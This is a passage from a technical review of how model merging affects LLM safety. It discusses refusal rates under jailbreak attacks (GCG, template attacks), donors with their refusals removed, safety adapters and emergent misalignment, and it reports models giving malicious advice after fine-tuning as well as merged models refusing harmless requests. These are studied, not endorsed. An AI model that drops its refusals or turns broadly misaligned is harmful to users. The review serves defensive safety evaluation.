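TIES has no disagreements to settle when there is only one task vector, and DARE preserves each value on average.

The merging method matters much more when several updates conflict. In *Are we Merging the Right Models?*, Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026) trained adapters for mathematics, code, instruction following, multilingual text and safety on Qwen 3.5 models of up to 4 billion parameters, then merged all five. They measured how often the merged model refused HarmBench requests, so higher is safer here. With each adapter trained to its best validation loss, the 4-billion-parameter model refused 25.5% of requests after simple averaging, 42% after task arithmetic and 53.5% after TIES. Training the adapters three times as long raised the TIES figure to 68.5%, while averaging never exceeded 25.5%.

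The likely reason is that averaging five adapters divides the safety update by five, while TIES keeps nearly the full change to any weight that only the safety adapter changed much. Another method, Greedy Soup, adds an adapter only if it improves a score on held-out data, which in this study measured accuracy. It reached at most 23% on the same model, and Kozodoi and colleagues suggest that it may have left out the safety adapter. Hammoud and colleagues found the same problem in their automatic search, where a procedure that selects for skill can discard safety without lowering the scores it uses to select.

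More elaborate methods don't reliably add skill either. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (Hitit, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) compared six methods on four base models, using twelve fine-tuned versions of each whose training goals could overlap or conflict. On sixteen capability benchmarks, only plain task arithmetic reliably improved on the base model. A company choosing between methods would therefore need to measure both accuracy and refusals with the components it plans to merge.

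### Weaknesses that plain requests miss

SkillSafe-Bench's static test used 400 plain requests, with no attempt to get around refusals. Ma, Shi and colleagues also ran GCG, an automated adaptive attack, on a random sample of 50 requests and scored the answers in the same way.

Qwen and Llama looked about equally safe on plain requests, but the GCG attack raised Qwen's attack success rates more. On the same 50 requests, the rates for Qwen's mathematics merges rose from 10–24% to 28–38%, while those for Llama's merges rose from 4–8% to 6–12%. With five times as many attack steps, the gap widened, with rates of 40% for Qwen and 12% for Llama. Mistral's merges already had rates above 50% on plain requests, and the attack made little difference.

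Unmerged Qwen went from 24% to 48% under the same attack, so its mathematics merges were no weaker than Qwen itself. The weakness was there before the merge, but the static test, which used plain requests, did not detect it.

A second attack, tested on more models, gave similar results. It puts each request into six publicly known templates, keeps the answer that looks least like a refusal, and passes it to the classifiers. The table compares unmerged models with their mathematics merges at λ = 0.6.

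| Base model | Plain requests, unmerged | Plain requests, merged | Template attack, unmerged | Template attack, merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 20% | 10% | 76% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 8% | 14% | 54% | 70% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2% | 2% | 64% | 60% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12% | 14% | 16% | 14% |

The merged Gemma had the lowest static rate (the rate on plain requests) of all six bases tested, at 2%, but the template attack succeeded against it 60% of the time. The attack succeeded 64% of the time against unmerged Gemma, so the merge did not cause the weakness. Against Llama's mathematics merges, it succeeded only 22% to 24% of the time. A low rate on plain requests therefore did not predict which models would resist an attack, and most of the weakness the attacks exposed came from the base models.

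Qwen2.5 14B is a possible exception. After merging, its attack success rate rose from 54% to 70% under the template attack, a difference of only 8 requests out of 50, and fell from 20% to 10% under GCG. The increase on plain requests, from 8% to 14%, is better evidence because it was measured on 400 requests. Merging in a harmless mathematics model can apparently reduce safety somewhat even when the base model starts with a low attack success rate.

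Merging can also create a weakness to attack, as it did in Phi-4-mini. With the refusal-removed donor at λ = 0.6, the model's compliance rate rose from 12% to 42% on plain requests and from 16% to 72% under the template attack. On Qwen2.5 7B, the same kind of donor raised the plain rate from 20% to 46%, but the template rate changed little, from 76% to 72%, because the attack already succeeded so often. Plain requests were therefore the better way to detect the donor's damage to that model. A company needs to run both tests before and after merging to tell what the merge changed.

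Ma, Shi and colleagues contrast static with adaptive testing, but their template attack is only loosely adaptive. It uses six templates, which the paper itself describes as a fixed set that goes beyond a single prompt. One template alone succeeded on 74% of requests against Qwen's mathematics merge, slightly more than the 70% for all six together. The combined rate can be lower because the attack selects the least refusing answer, which the classifiers sometimes label safe. A better static test would have caught much of what the plain requests missed, with little extra effort.

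An adaptive attack can also miss weaknesses. GCG succeeded on none of the 50 requests against unmerged Gemma and on 4% against its mathematics merge, while the templates succeeded on 60% or more against both. Against Phi-4-mini's mathematics merge, GCG succeeded on 32% and the templates on 14%. The Gemma merge therefore appears more resistant than the Phi-4-mini merge when tested only with GCG, but less resistant when tested only with the templates.

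### Donors that look harmless

Companies will more often merge in an adapter trained on ordinary data than a model without refusals, which most will not knowingly merge in. The evidence on whether refusals survive merging with these adapters is mixed.

Ma, Shi and colleagues trained an adapter on Alpaca, a public set of everyday instructions and answers, and merged it into Qwen2.5 7B. The attack success rate on plain requests rose from 20% to 28%, or roughly 34 more harmful answers out of 400. The rate under GCG was 52%, compared with 48% for unmerged Qwen, but that difference is too small to mean much with 50 requests. The adapter also passed the paper's weight-based screen for refusal removal. Merging an adapter trained on code gave lower rates, 24% on plain requests and 50% under GCG.

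The general-instruction result fits what researchers have seen when they fine-tune a safety-trained model without merging. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) notes that fine-tuning on harmless data typically raises the attack success rate sharply, sometimes after as few as 100 examples. General-instruction data may be riskier than mathematics data because it teaches a model to comply with all kinds of requests and contains few refusals. SkillSafe-Bench did not test this explanation.

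Other researchers have merged models trained for ordinary tasks and found no loss of safety. In *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026), a base model gave safe answers to 71.25% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, and to 73.75% after a coding model and a multilingual model were both merged in. *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (2026) merged five task-specific models in all ten pairs and found that, without an attack, the merged models complied with almost none of the harmful requests in AdvBench. Both papers are mainly about attacks and used these merges to check ordinary behavior.

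These results are encouraging for the clinic company because they come from real combinations rather than a single change, but they cover only plain requests. Gemma's rate on plain requests was also near zero before and after merging, yet the template attack still succeeded most of the time. The safety margin can also shrink while the rate stays near zero, which leaves less room for the next adapter or steering vector.

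### Merging back toward the pretrained model

Developers sometimes merge a chat model with the pretrained model it came from to recover something that later training damaged. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, did this because chat models tend to be overconfident. They made a series of merges between the pretrained model (λ = 0) and the chat model (λ = 1). Some of the merged models were more accurate than either original and much less overconfident than the chat model.

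The same merge also removes part of the safety training. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier measured this with the benchmarks ToxiGen, which covers toxic language, and WMDP, which tests knowledge that could help someone build weapons or carry out cyberattacks. A safer model scores higher on ToxiGen and lower on WMDP.

| Model and benchmark | Pretrained | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.9 | Chat model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
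| Gemma 3 12B, ToxiGen | 43.2 | 43.3 | 58.2 | 86.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, ToxiGen | 60.3 | 58.5 | 58.1 | 82.8 |
| Gemma 3 12B, WMDP | 56.2 | 58.8 | 58.3 | 56.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, WMDP | 60.8 | 62.1 | 62.1 | 58.4 |

Toxicity got worse quickly. At λ = 0.9, only a tenth of the way back to the pretrained model, Gemma had lost about two-thirds of its improvement on ToxiGen and Qwen had lost all of it. This looks like the sudden loss of safety that the "safety basin" picture predicts, though ToxiGen does not measure refusals.

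WMDP scores stayed nearly flat after merging, but this offers little reassurance about refusals because the benchmark measures hazardous knowledge, not whether a model will share it. Both chat models had nearly the same hazardous knowledge as their pretrained versions, so merging could restore little.

Hu, Minixhofer and Collier argue that any merge of this kind is "inherently at least as safe as the base model alone". Their own measurements don't quite support this. All nine Qwen merges scored below pretrained Qwen on ToxiGen, by 1.0 to 2.5 points, and all nine Gemma merges scored above pretrained Gemma on WMDP, by 1.0 to 2.6 points. These differences are small and could partly be noise. Nine results in the same direction are also weaker evidence than they seem, because merges at neighboring values of λ are nearly the same model. Still, interpolation doesn't guarantee that a merge will be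 as safe as its least safe parent, and two of the three-model merges by Hammoud and colleagues were considerably less safe than that.

The claim also leaves out how useful the model would be to someone with harmful aims. On a test of following instructions, pretrained Gemma scored 19.4% and the chat model scored 77.1%. The merge at λ = 0.9 scored 76.2%, almost as high as the chat model, even though it had lost much of the toxicity training. A pretrained model that seldom does what a user asks may be less dangerous in practice, even if its toxicity score is worse.

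For the clinic company, the relevant comparison is with the chat model its doctors would otherwise use, and both merges at λ = 0.9 were clearly worse than that model on toxicity. The part of the argument about public risk compares the merges with the pretrained model instead, and holds that publishing a merge adds no new danger because anyone can already download that model.

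## Adding safety training as one of the parts

If merging can weaken refusals, the clinic company might try to restore them by adding safety training as one more part. It could load a safety adapter alongside the medical and formatting adapters, add a task vector that contains a chat model's safety training, or repair the medical adapter before combining it. But the safety part also has to survive the combination. When Kozodoi and colleagues merged five adapters, including a safety adapter, the model produced by simple averaging refused far fewer harmful requests than the one produced by TIES.

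### Two safety skills in one merge

To be safe, a clinic's assistant might need to judge how risky a medical question is as well as decline dangerous ones. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) merged two models, each trained in one of these skills. Both started from the safety-trained chat version of Gemma 3 1B. One used about 9,000 examples to learn to grade medical prompts for harm on a scale from 0 to 3. The other used about 262,000 examples to learn to refuse jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request to avoid a refusal.

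The two models were merged at equal weights with four methods, so this tests two changes combined. The refusal column gives the share of jailbreaks refused, so a higher value is safer.

| Model | Grading accuracy | Jailbreaks refused | False refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B, unmodified | 0.3% | 28.7% | 7.1% |
| Grading model | 77.0% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Refusal model | 0.8% | 88.0% | 26.2% |
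| Merged, linear averaging | 12.7% | 81.1% | 19.0% |
| Merged, SLERP | 12.9% | 81.2% | 19.5% |
| Merged, TIES | 0.6% | 82.2% | 25.7% |
| Merged, DARE then TIES | 0.8% | 85.3% | 27.1% |

Refusal survived every merge, but so did most of the refusal model's tendency to decline harmless requests. Even in the best merge, grading fell from 77% to 12.9%.

Choudhary and colleagues describe this as refusal overwriting the recognition of harm, but the accuracy figures can't quite show that. Guessing among four grades would score about 25%, but unmodified Gemma scored 0.3%, so the low-scoring models were probably not producing grades. A merged model may still recognize harm but respond with a refusal instead of a number. The grading model's refusal rate of 0.8% is also hard to interpret, because a model that answers a jailbreak with a grade has neither refused nor complied.

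The loss seems to come from the unequal sizes of the two updates rather than from conflict between them. Their task vectors were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of 0.011, but the refusal update was 4 to 5 times as long in every layer, probably because its training set was about 29 times as large. For perpendicular vectors with a length ratio of 4.5, the formula from Yoshida and colleagues gives the sum a cosine of 0.98 with the refusal update and only 0.22 with the grading update. TIES makes the imbalance worse. Where the two updates had opposite signs for a weight change, it kept the refusal update's sign 73.5% of the time.

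Choudhary and colleagues checked whether the extra data was responsible by retraining the refusal model on about 9,000 examples and repeating the merges. With the smaller training set, the refusal update had about one-fortieth as many large weight changes.

| Model, matched data | Grading accuracy | Jailbreaks refused | False refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal model | 0.4% | 77.0% | 30.9% |
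| Merged, linear averaging | 10.5% | 58.8% | 18.1% |
| Merged, SLERP | 10.5% | 58.8% | 18.1% |
| Merged, TIES | 0.4% | 69.2% | 20.9% |
| Merged, DARE then TIES | 20.0% | 29.2% | 7.6% |

The last row fits the explanation based on size. With a smaller refusal update, DARE followed by TIES kept more of the grading ability and lost most of the refusals. The other merges don't fit it as well. Linear averaging adds half of the grading update in both runs, so if a large refusal update had been interfering with grading, a smaller one should have helped. Instead, grading accuracy fell from 12.7% to 10.5%. Perhaps halving the grading update is enough to ruin grading accuracy, whatever the other model is. Merging the grading model with unmodified Gemma would test this, but the study didn't include that merge.

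The retrained refusal model was also weaker, refusing 77% of jailbreaks instead of 88%, so both the size of the update and the strength of the behavior changed. Choudhary and colleagues suggest separating the two effects by scaling the two full-data updates to the same length before merging, but they leave this to future work.

They also looked for the damage inside the model by finding which of Gemma's 104 attention heads (units that move information between tokens) each model needed for its task. Counting the heads that survived a merge did not show which behavior survived. After linear averaging, the merged model still needed 82% of the heads that only the refusal model had used, but 43% of those that only the grading model had used. After DARE followed by TIES, the figures were 29% and 60%, yet that merge refused the most jailbreaks and could hardly grade at all.

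The experiment covers one very small model and one pair of skills merged at equal weights, and adds nothing to the merged models afterwards. It does suggest that a company should test each safety skill separately, because a merged model with a high refusal rate may have lost a subtler skill the company was relying on.

### Merging a safety adapter or training on top of it

*LoRI* compares two ways of using a safety adapter with several task adapters. The first merges the safety adapter into every combination. The second trains the safety adapter first and then continues training it on each task, so every task adapter already contains safety training.

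The paper also changes how adapters are trained, to reduce interference between them. Training normally sets both of an adapter's thin matrices, A and B. LoRI fills A with random numbers and trains only B. Two large random matrices are almost certain to be nearly at right angles, so adapters with separate random A matrices are too. A sparse version trains only the 10% of values in B that matter most for the task, after a trial run to identify them.

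For the first option, the paper merged four adapters on Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, one each for language understanding, mathematics, code and safety. The table gives the share of harmful requests refused, so higher is safer. The LoRI rows are for the version that trains all of B.

| Combination | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Safety adapter alone (LoRI) | 92.8% | 94.7% |
| Four LoRI adapters, full updates added | 86.6% | 83.8% |
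| Four ordinary adapters, full updates added | 84.4% | 75.6% |
| Four ordinary adapters, thin matrices added first | 79.4% | 76.6% |
| Four ordinary adapters, TIES | 77.8% | 81.9% |
| Four ordinary adapters, DARE | 74.1% | 83.4% |

Even the best merges were clearly less safe than the safety adapter alone. On Llama, the share of harmful requests that the model did not refuse nearly doubled, from 7.2% to 13.4%. Keeping the adapters at right angles improved safety only a little. The LoRI merge was safer than the best ordinary merge by 2.2 percentage points on Llama and 0.4 on Mistral. On Mistral, however, it also solved far more mathematics problems than the DARE merge (52.4% compared with 43.0%).

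Some of the loss may come from the mixing weights rather than interference. Each adapter in these merges had a weight of 0.4, so the safety adapter acted at less than half its trained strength. The methods also ranked differently on the two models. DARE had the lowest refusal rate on Llama but the highest of the ordinary merges on Mistral, so it is hard to recommend any method without testing it on the model in question.

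*LoRI* concludes that merging is not enough where an application needs strong safety guarantees, and recommends the second option. The risk of that option is that later training erases the safety training. This happened with ordinary adapters, most severely after training on about 170,000 language-understanding examples. The sparse version kept the most safety, with a higher refusal rate than the full LoRI safety adapter alone. The values in B selected for two tasks usually overlap by only about 1%, so training on the second task leaves most of the safety values unchanged. However, the sparse adapters generally learned their tasks less well.

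These results cover only refusals of harmful requests, not false refusals. The first option tests several adapters at once. In the second, each model has one adapter trained in two rounds. The experiments do not combine those adapters, which a company would need to do if it wanted medical and formatting skills in the same model.

### Adapters that switch on with estimated risk

An ordinary safety adapter acts on every prompt, including a harmless question about appointment times. *CLEAR* (2026) makes its strength depend on how risky the prompt appears. A layer with weights W and safety update ΔW computes

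h′ = (W + g(x)ΔW)h

where g(x) is a number between 0 and 1 for prompt x. It works like a mixing weight that changes with each prompt. At g = 0 the model is unchanged, and at g = 1 the safety adapter has its full effect.

A small network called a gate sets g. The model first runs on the prompt with the safety adapter switched off, and the gate computes g from the activations in three layers. The model then writes its whole answer with g fixed. In training, the gate learns to score harmful prompts higher than harmless ones, with extra weight on pairs it confuses. The adapter learns only from harmful prompts paired with safe replies.

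The table compares four versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct, which was already safety-trained. False refusals are refusals of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

| Version | Attack success rate | False refusal rate | Mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 32.3% | 2.8% | 75.1% |
| All weights retrained for safety | 2.0% | 10.8% | 66.3% |
| Safety adapter always on | 0.0% | 6.4% | 66.7% |
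| Safety adapter with gate | 0.5% | 4.8% | 73.5% |

The gate kept almost all of the safety gain and avoided most of the loss in mathematics. But the gated model scored slightly lower on a test of general knowledge than the model with the adapter always on, and in Gemma 2 2B the gate raised the false refusal rate from the always-on adapter's 4.4% to 9.6%.

Safety now depends on the gate as well as the adapter, because a harmful prompt with a low score gets little or no protection. The gate's reliability varied with model size. Among Qwen2.5 models, the chance that a harmful prompt scored higher than a harmless one was 78% at 0.5 billion parameters and 96% at 7 billion.

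*CLEAR* also reports an adaptive test on Gemma 2 2B, in which the attacker altered the model's activations directly. The attack succeeded 0% to 18.4% of the time, depending on the layer, compared with 31% to 54% when the adapter was always on. The defense included an extra step that used the gate's score to pull suspicious activations back toward those of harmless prompts, so the result does not isolate the effect of the gated adapter. The test is also weak evidence about users who can only type prompts. A more relevant test for a deployer would reword harmful requests until the gate gave them a low score.

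Each experiment adds one safety adapter to one model, and none loads a task adapter at the same time. In one experiment, the model had already been through other safety training. The gated adapter cut that model's attack success rate from 22.5% to 0.5% but raised its false refusals from 2.0% to 9.2%.

### Adding a chat model's safety training to a specialist

The company might prefer to start from a specialist model and give it the safety training of a chat model. Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues (2025), in *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs*, call their method for this MergeAlign. It needs a specialist and a chat model that both came from the same pretrained model. Subtracting the pretrained weights from each gives a domain vector and an alignment vector, and MergeAlign adds both back at full strength:

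θ(merged) = θ(pretrained) + τ(domain) + τ(alignment)

A medical version of Llama 3 8B gave unsafe answers to 32.2% of the BeaverTails prompts. Adding the alignment vector from Llama 3 8B Instruct reduced this to 0.3%, slightly below the Instruct model's own 0.7%. The medical model's average score on five medical benchmarks barely changed, from 61.4 to 61.3, while the Instruct model scored 58.1. A finance model gave similar results.

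This looks far better than the biomedical merges by Hammoud and colleagues, which gave unsafe answers at least 7.4% of the time on prompts from the same collection. The two studies used different specialists, so the comparison is loose, but the arithmetic offers a likely reason. The pretrained model plus the alignment vector is simply the chat model, so MergeAlign computes

θ(chat) + τ(domain)

Hammoud and colleagues measured the specialist's task vector from the chat model, so merging it in gives

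θ(chat) + λ(τ(domain) − τ(alignment))

MergeAlign's formula does not include the subtracted term that removes part of the safety training. The company can therefore avoid one source of damage by measuring a specialist's task vector relative to the pretrained model the specialist started from, if it knows which model that was.

The rewritten formula also shows that MergeAlign makes a single change to a safety-trained model, even though it uses two vectors. Thakkar and colleagues did not then add a second domain vector or another adapter. They also did not measure false refusals, and their safety tests used fixed prompts.

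The method does not work for every specialist. It made a Qwen2.5 code model safer with little loss of coding performance, but it made a Qwen2.5 mathematics model worse at both safety and mathematics. Thakkar and colleagues suggest that mathematical reasoning is especially sensitive to changes in the weights. Alternatively, the mathematics model's weights may have moved too far from the chat model's, since merging works best between models whose weights are close. Randomly deleting half of the weight changes before merging, as DARE does, improved both results somewhat but did not return mathematical performance to its original level.

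### Repairing a task adapter after training

The repairs in this group start from the chat model and assume that training a task adapter has already weakened its refusals. The simplest is to merge the tuned model with the chat model it started from. Farn, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, use a weighted average:

θ(merged) = (1 − λ)θ(chat) + λθ(tuned)

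This is the same as adding the adapter to the chat model at a mixing weight below 1. Merging a chat model back toward its pretrained version uses the same arithmetic, but here the original model is the safe one.

One study fine-tuned three chat models of 2 to 8 billion parameters for reasoning, medical dialogue, code and tool use, then merged each fine-tuned model with its original chat model at mixing weights from 0.1 to 0.9. Fine-tuning raised the attack success rate in every case. Merging often brought the rate back close to the chat model's while keeping the new skill, and sometimes improved the skill further. Stronger regularization during training, which discourages large or fragile weight changes, limited the increase in attack success much less than merging did.

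Farn and colleagues chose the final mixing weight by task score alone. Hammoud and colleagues found that choosing this way could produce an unsafe model, but some of their candidates inherited a specialist model's lack of safety training. In Farn and colleagues' study, every candidate lies between the chat model and a version of it with one harmless skill added, so selecting by task score can do less damage to safety.

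Shrinking the whole adapter also shrinks parts of it that do no harm. Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMERGE*, repair only the layers that look unsafe. They first train a separate safety adapter on the same chat model, using between 100 and 2,500 examples. Then, for each layer, they subtract the pretrained weights from the chat weights to get V, which shows how chat and safety training changed that layer. They use V to project the task adapter's update ΔW onto the directions of that change:

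CΔW, where C = VVᵀ/‖V‖

If ΔW lies mostly along those directions, it will have a high cosine similarity with its own projection. If the similarity falls below a threshold, usually between 0.6 and 0.8, they replace the layer's update with a weighted average of the task and safety updates:

αΔW(task) + (1 − α)ΔW(safety)

Layers above the threshold keep the task update unchanged.

In one test close to the clinic company's case, they trained an adapter for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on medical research questions, then compared several repairs, including a variant of merging back with the chat model.

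| Version | Medical accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chat model | 74.4% | 11.3% |
| With medical adapter | 78.8% | 23.5% |
| Safety examples mixed into the medical training | 78.5% | 11.8% |
| Merged back with the chat model | 77.4% | 14.2% |
| SafeMERGE | 79.0% | 9.1% |

On the same model with a mathematics adapter, SafeMERGE cut the attack success rate from 28.3% to 8.8%. The repaired models were slightly safer than the original chat model, probably because the safety adapter adds training that the chat model never had. Mixing safety examples into the medical data worked nearly as well, and a company that trains its own adapter can use this method and skip the repair. SafeMERGE is more useful for an adapter that someone else trained.

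Choosing layers by direction worked better than choosing them by the distance between weights. When Djuhera and colleagues used distance, mathematics accuracy fell from 78.2% to 42.1%, and the attack success rate fell only to 17.4%. This result fits the threshold model.

However, an update and its exact opposite get the same similarity score, because reversing the sign of ΔW also reverses its projection and leaves the cosine between them unchanged. An update that strengthened the chat model's safety training would score the same as an opposite update that undid it. This matters little for an adapter trained on medical questions, since there is no particular reason to expect its update to point directly opposite to V, but it could matter for a donor whose refusals someone had removed.

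Both studies tested only fixed, direct requests, not jailbreaks. Their main experiments repaired one adapter on one safety-trained model and added no further adapter or merge.

### Screening a donor before merging

SkillSafe-Bench, whose main results appear in the previous section, includes a screen for donors that lack refusals and a way to repair those donors. Both need the models' weights but no prompts or training data. Ma, Shi and colleagues compare the weights of a safety-trained model with those of a public version that no longer refuses. The main directions of the difference in each layer form the safety subspace S.

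Disturbing the subspace S in the original Qwen2.5 7B model raised the attack success rate from 20% to 64%, while scores for mathematics and general knowledge each fell by about one percentage point. S therefore seems to affect refusals and little else.

The screen measures how much of a donor's task vector lies in S. Genuine skills should have almost no overlap with it, and a large overlap suggests that the donor will weaken refusals. The repair, called SubSafe-Merge, subtracts the overlapping part before the merge:

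τ′ = τ − P(τ)

where P(τ) is the projection of the task vector onto S.

The repair worked well for the donor whose refusals had been deliberately removed. The merged Qwen's attack success rate on plain requests fell from 46% to 18%, slightly below unmerged Qwen's. The repair did almost nothing for a donor that had lost its refusals through ordinary fine-tuning. That donor passed the screen, and the projection lowered the merged model's rate only from 47% to 45%.

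The difference probably comes from how the researchers estimated the subspace. The model they used to find S had lost its refusals by the same method as the first donor, so the screen was built to detect that kind of change. Fine-tuning can weaken refusals through other changes to the weights, as it also did in the adapter trained on everyday instructions. Failing the screen is therefore good reason to reject or repair a donor, but passing it is only weak evidence that the donor is safe. Ma, Shi and colleagues treat the screen as a way to decide which models to attack first, not as a replacement for attacking them. Their repair also cannot fix weaknesses that the base model had before the merge, such as Qwen's poor resistance to template attacks.

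SafeMERGE and this screen apply opposite rules to different sets of safety directions. SafeMERGE treats a small overlap with its directions as the warning sign, while the screen treats a large overlap as the warning sign. SafeMERGE compares the chat model with its pretrained version, so its directions include everything the model learned about following instructions and holding a conversation. Ma, Shi and colleagues compare two chat models that differ mainly in whether they refuse, so their directions are narrower. An update that stays within SafeMERGE's broad set is probably consistent with chat training, but one that stays within the narrow set is probably changing refusals. A company that used the directions from one method with the rule from the other could mistake safe updates for unsafe ones and unsafe updates for safe ones.

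Each projection result comes from merging one donor into one safety-trained model, so the results do not show how a repaired model would respond if another adapter were added.

### Adding another part after the repair

The clinic company has two adapters, and most of these methods repair one adapter at a time. Whether the two stay safe when combined depends partly on how they were repaired.

Merging an adapter back toward the chat model shrinks its effect but does not remove it. In the invented threshold example, merging parts A and B each halfway back would lower their failure rates from 8.1% and 11.5% to 1.4% and 1.8%, and both might pass a safety test. Stacking the two repaired adapters would give a failure rate of 9.7%, because their remaining shifts add up.

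SafeMERGE has a different problem, which is that two updates can each pass its check while their sum fails. Suppose a layer's update has two numbers, and the safety directions cover only the first. The updates (1, 1) and (−1, 1) each have a similarity of 0.71 with their projections, so both pass at a threshold of 0.7. Their sum, (0, 2), lies entirely outside the safety directions, so it fails. The company could avoid this by checking the sum of its adapters instead, but it would have to repeat the check whenever it changed an adapter or a mixing weight.

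The projection used in SubSafe-Merge avoids this problem. Removing the overlap from each task vector before adding them gives exactly the same weights as removing it from their sum. If neither task vector has any component in S, no weighted sum of them has one either. But the projection protects only against changes inside S, and the everyday-instruction adapter weakened refusals while passing the screen. Several such adapters could each reduce the safety margin without the projection removing any of the changes responsible.

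If each adapter already contains safety training, combining them can change the strength of that training. Suppose the medical adapter is roughly S + M and the formatting adapter is roughly S + F, where S is now the safety update they share. Stacking them at full strength gives 2S + M + F, which has twice the safety update that either adapter had in testing and might make the model refuse too many harmless questions. Averaging them gives S + (M + F)/2, which keeps the safety update at its intended strength but halves the medical and formatting updates. The shared starting point also weakens LoRI's argument for low interference, because adapters that continue from one safety adapter have the same random matrix A instead of separate ones.

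With CLEAR, a later adapter could weaken safety without changing the safety adapter. The gate was trained on the original model's activations, which a medical adapter changes. If that change made questions about dangerous doses look more routine to the gate, g would fall and the safety adapter would have less effect. The company could switch off its task adapters during the first pass, so that the gate scores each prompt from the kind of activations it was trained on. The safety adapter would then switch on at the right strength, but it would still be combined with task adapters that were absent when it was trained.

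## What merging does to emergent misalignment

Refusal tests can miss harmful behavior in a merged model, because a model that declines every dangerous request on a list can still give harmful advice in response to an ordinary question. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, a safety-trained OpenAI model, on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and it began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. They called this emergent misalignment, meaning broad misalignment that appears after training on narrow harmful data.

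Training data other than code can also cause emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect and also produced it with incorrect advice on eight subjects, including health, law and personal finance. After training on bad car-maintenance advice, GPT-4o suggested bank robbery when asked for quick ways to make money.

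This matters to the clinic company because a medical adapter from someone else may have been trained on bad advice. Hammoud and colleagues showed that a merged model can inherit unsafe answers from one parent, but they tested their merged models with unsafe prompts rather than ordinary questions.

### How common it is

Emergent misalignment from insecure code is less common than the early results suggested. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models of up to 671 billion parameters on insecure code and, to control for the effect of fine-tuning itself, separately on secure code. Each model then completed 240 neutral sentence openings, and they repeated the whole experiment with a second random seed. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B were significantly more misaligned after insecure code in both runs. Three other models showed the effect in one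 run. GPT-4o still showed it when they retested it.

Training on bad medical advice had a much wider effect, producing misalignment in all 12 models. Part of the difference arises because the sentence openings cover harm and human safety, which are close to what the medical data taught. On TruthfulQA, a separate test of truthfulness, only 7 of the 12 models got worse.

Stopping training early also helped less with medical advice than with code. Five of the seven affected code runs reached at least 90% of the coding task before any misalignment appeared, but none of the medical-advice runs got that far in their task first. The figure of 2 in 12 should therefore give little reassurance to a company working in medicine.

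### Merging two misaligned adapters

In *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*, Zhou and Rodolà (2026) tested what happens when a developer merges an adapter that causes emergent misalignment. They used four public adapters, trained on either bad medical advice or risky financial advice, for the chat versions of Qwen2.5 14B and Llama 3.1 8B. Each adapter has a narrow effect (harmful answers in its own field) and a broad effect (misaligned answers to general questions).

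They mixed each adapter with a partner:

ΔW(λ) = (1 − λ)ΔW(misaligned) + λΔW(partner)

The mixing weight λ here applies to the partner, so a higher λ leaves less of the misaligned adapter. Zhou and Rodolà first rescaled the partner's update in each part of the network to the same length as the misaligned one. Without this step, λ = 0.3 could change the model slightly with one partner and drastically with another.

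To measure the broad effect, they asked eight general questions, such as what the model would do if it ruled the world. To measure the narrow effect, they put the same kinds of questions in a medical or financial setting. For example, a user who says "I feel bored" became one who is bored while waiting in a bank. Another language model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, which excluded gibberish.

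The table shows how much of the broad misalignment remained, as a percentage of the original adapter's rate. When both adapters were misaligned, it is a percentage of the weighted average of their rates.

| Model and partner | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.2 | λ = 0.3 | λ = 0.4 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, misaligned partner | 89% | 91% | 83% | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| Qwen, harmless partner | 78% | 62% | 37% | 10% | 1% | 0% |
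| Llama, misaligned partner | 92% | 86% | 88% | 83% | 92% | 91% |
| Llama, harmless partner | 77% | 45% | 19% | 5% | 1% | 0% |

Merging two misaligned adapters preserved 83% to 96% of the broad misalignment at every mixing weight. When a misaligned adapter was merged equally with a harmless one, only 1% remained.

The medical and financial adapters probably don't dilute each other, even though they learned from different data, because their broad effects run through the same parts of the model. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) studied medical, financial and extreme-sports adapters for Qwen2.5 14B. The changes they made to the model's activations had a similarity of 0.90, where 1 means the same direction, compared with 0.11 for matched random adapters.

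Studies of model components support the same conclusion. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, trained adapters on the same three subjects for Qwen2.5 3B. They ranked attention heads by their contribution to the misalignment, and the same three heads were in the top five for every adapter. Restoring the original outputs of the top five heads cut the financial adapter's misalignment rate from 50.7% to 12.5%, but the medical adapter's fell only from 38.9% to 22.9%. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that deleting weights identified from one harmful subject often reduced the misalignment caused by later training on another.

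If the broad effects of the medical and financial adapters share a direction, merging the two at half strength pushes the model about as far as either does at full strength. A harmless adapter adds nothing in that direction, so merging it with either one leaves only half the push. The table suggests that half is not enough to change many answers, which fits the threshold model.

By this reasoning, stacking two misaligned adapters at full strength should make the model worse than either alone, but the one related experiment does not support that. Nadaf added together four adapters trained on different kinds of bad data and measured how much they raised the probability of a fixed set of misaligned answers. The sum raised it less than three of the four adapters each did alone. However, this does not measure how often the combined model would write such answers itself.

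### Narrow harm can outlast broad misalignment

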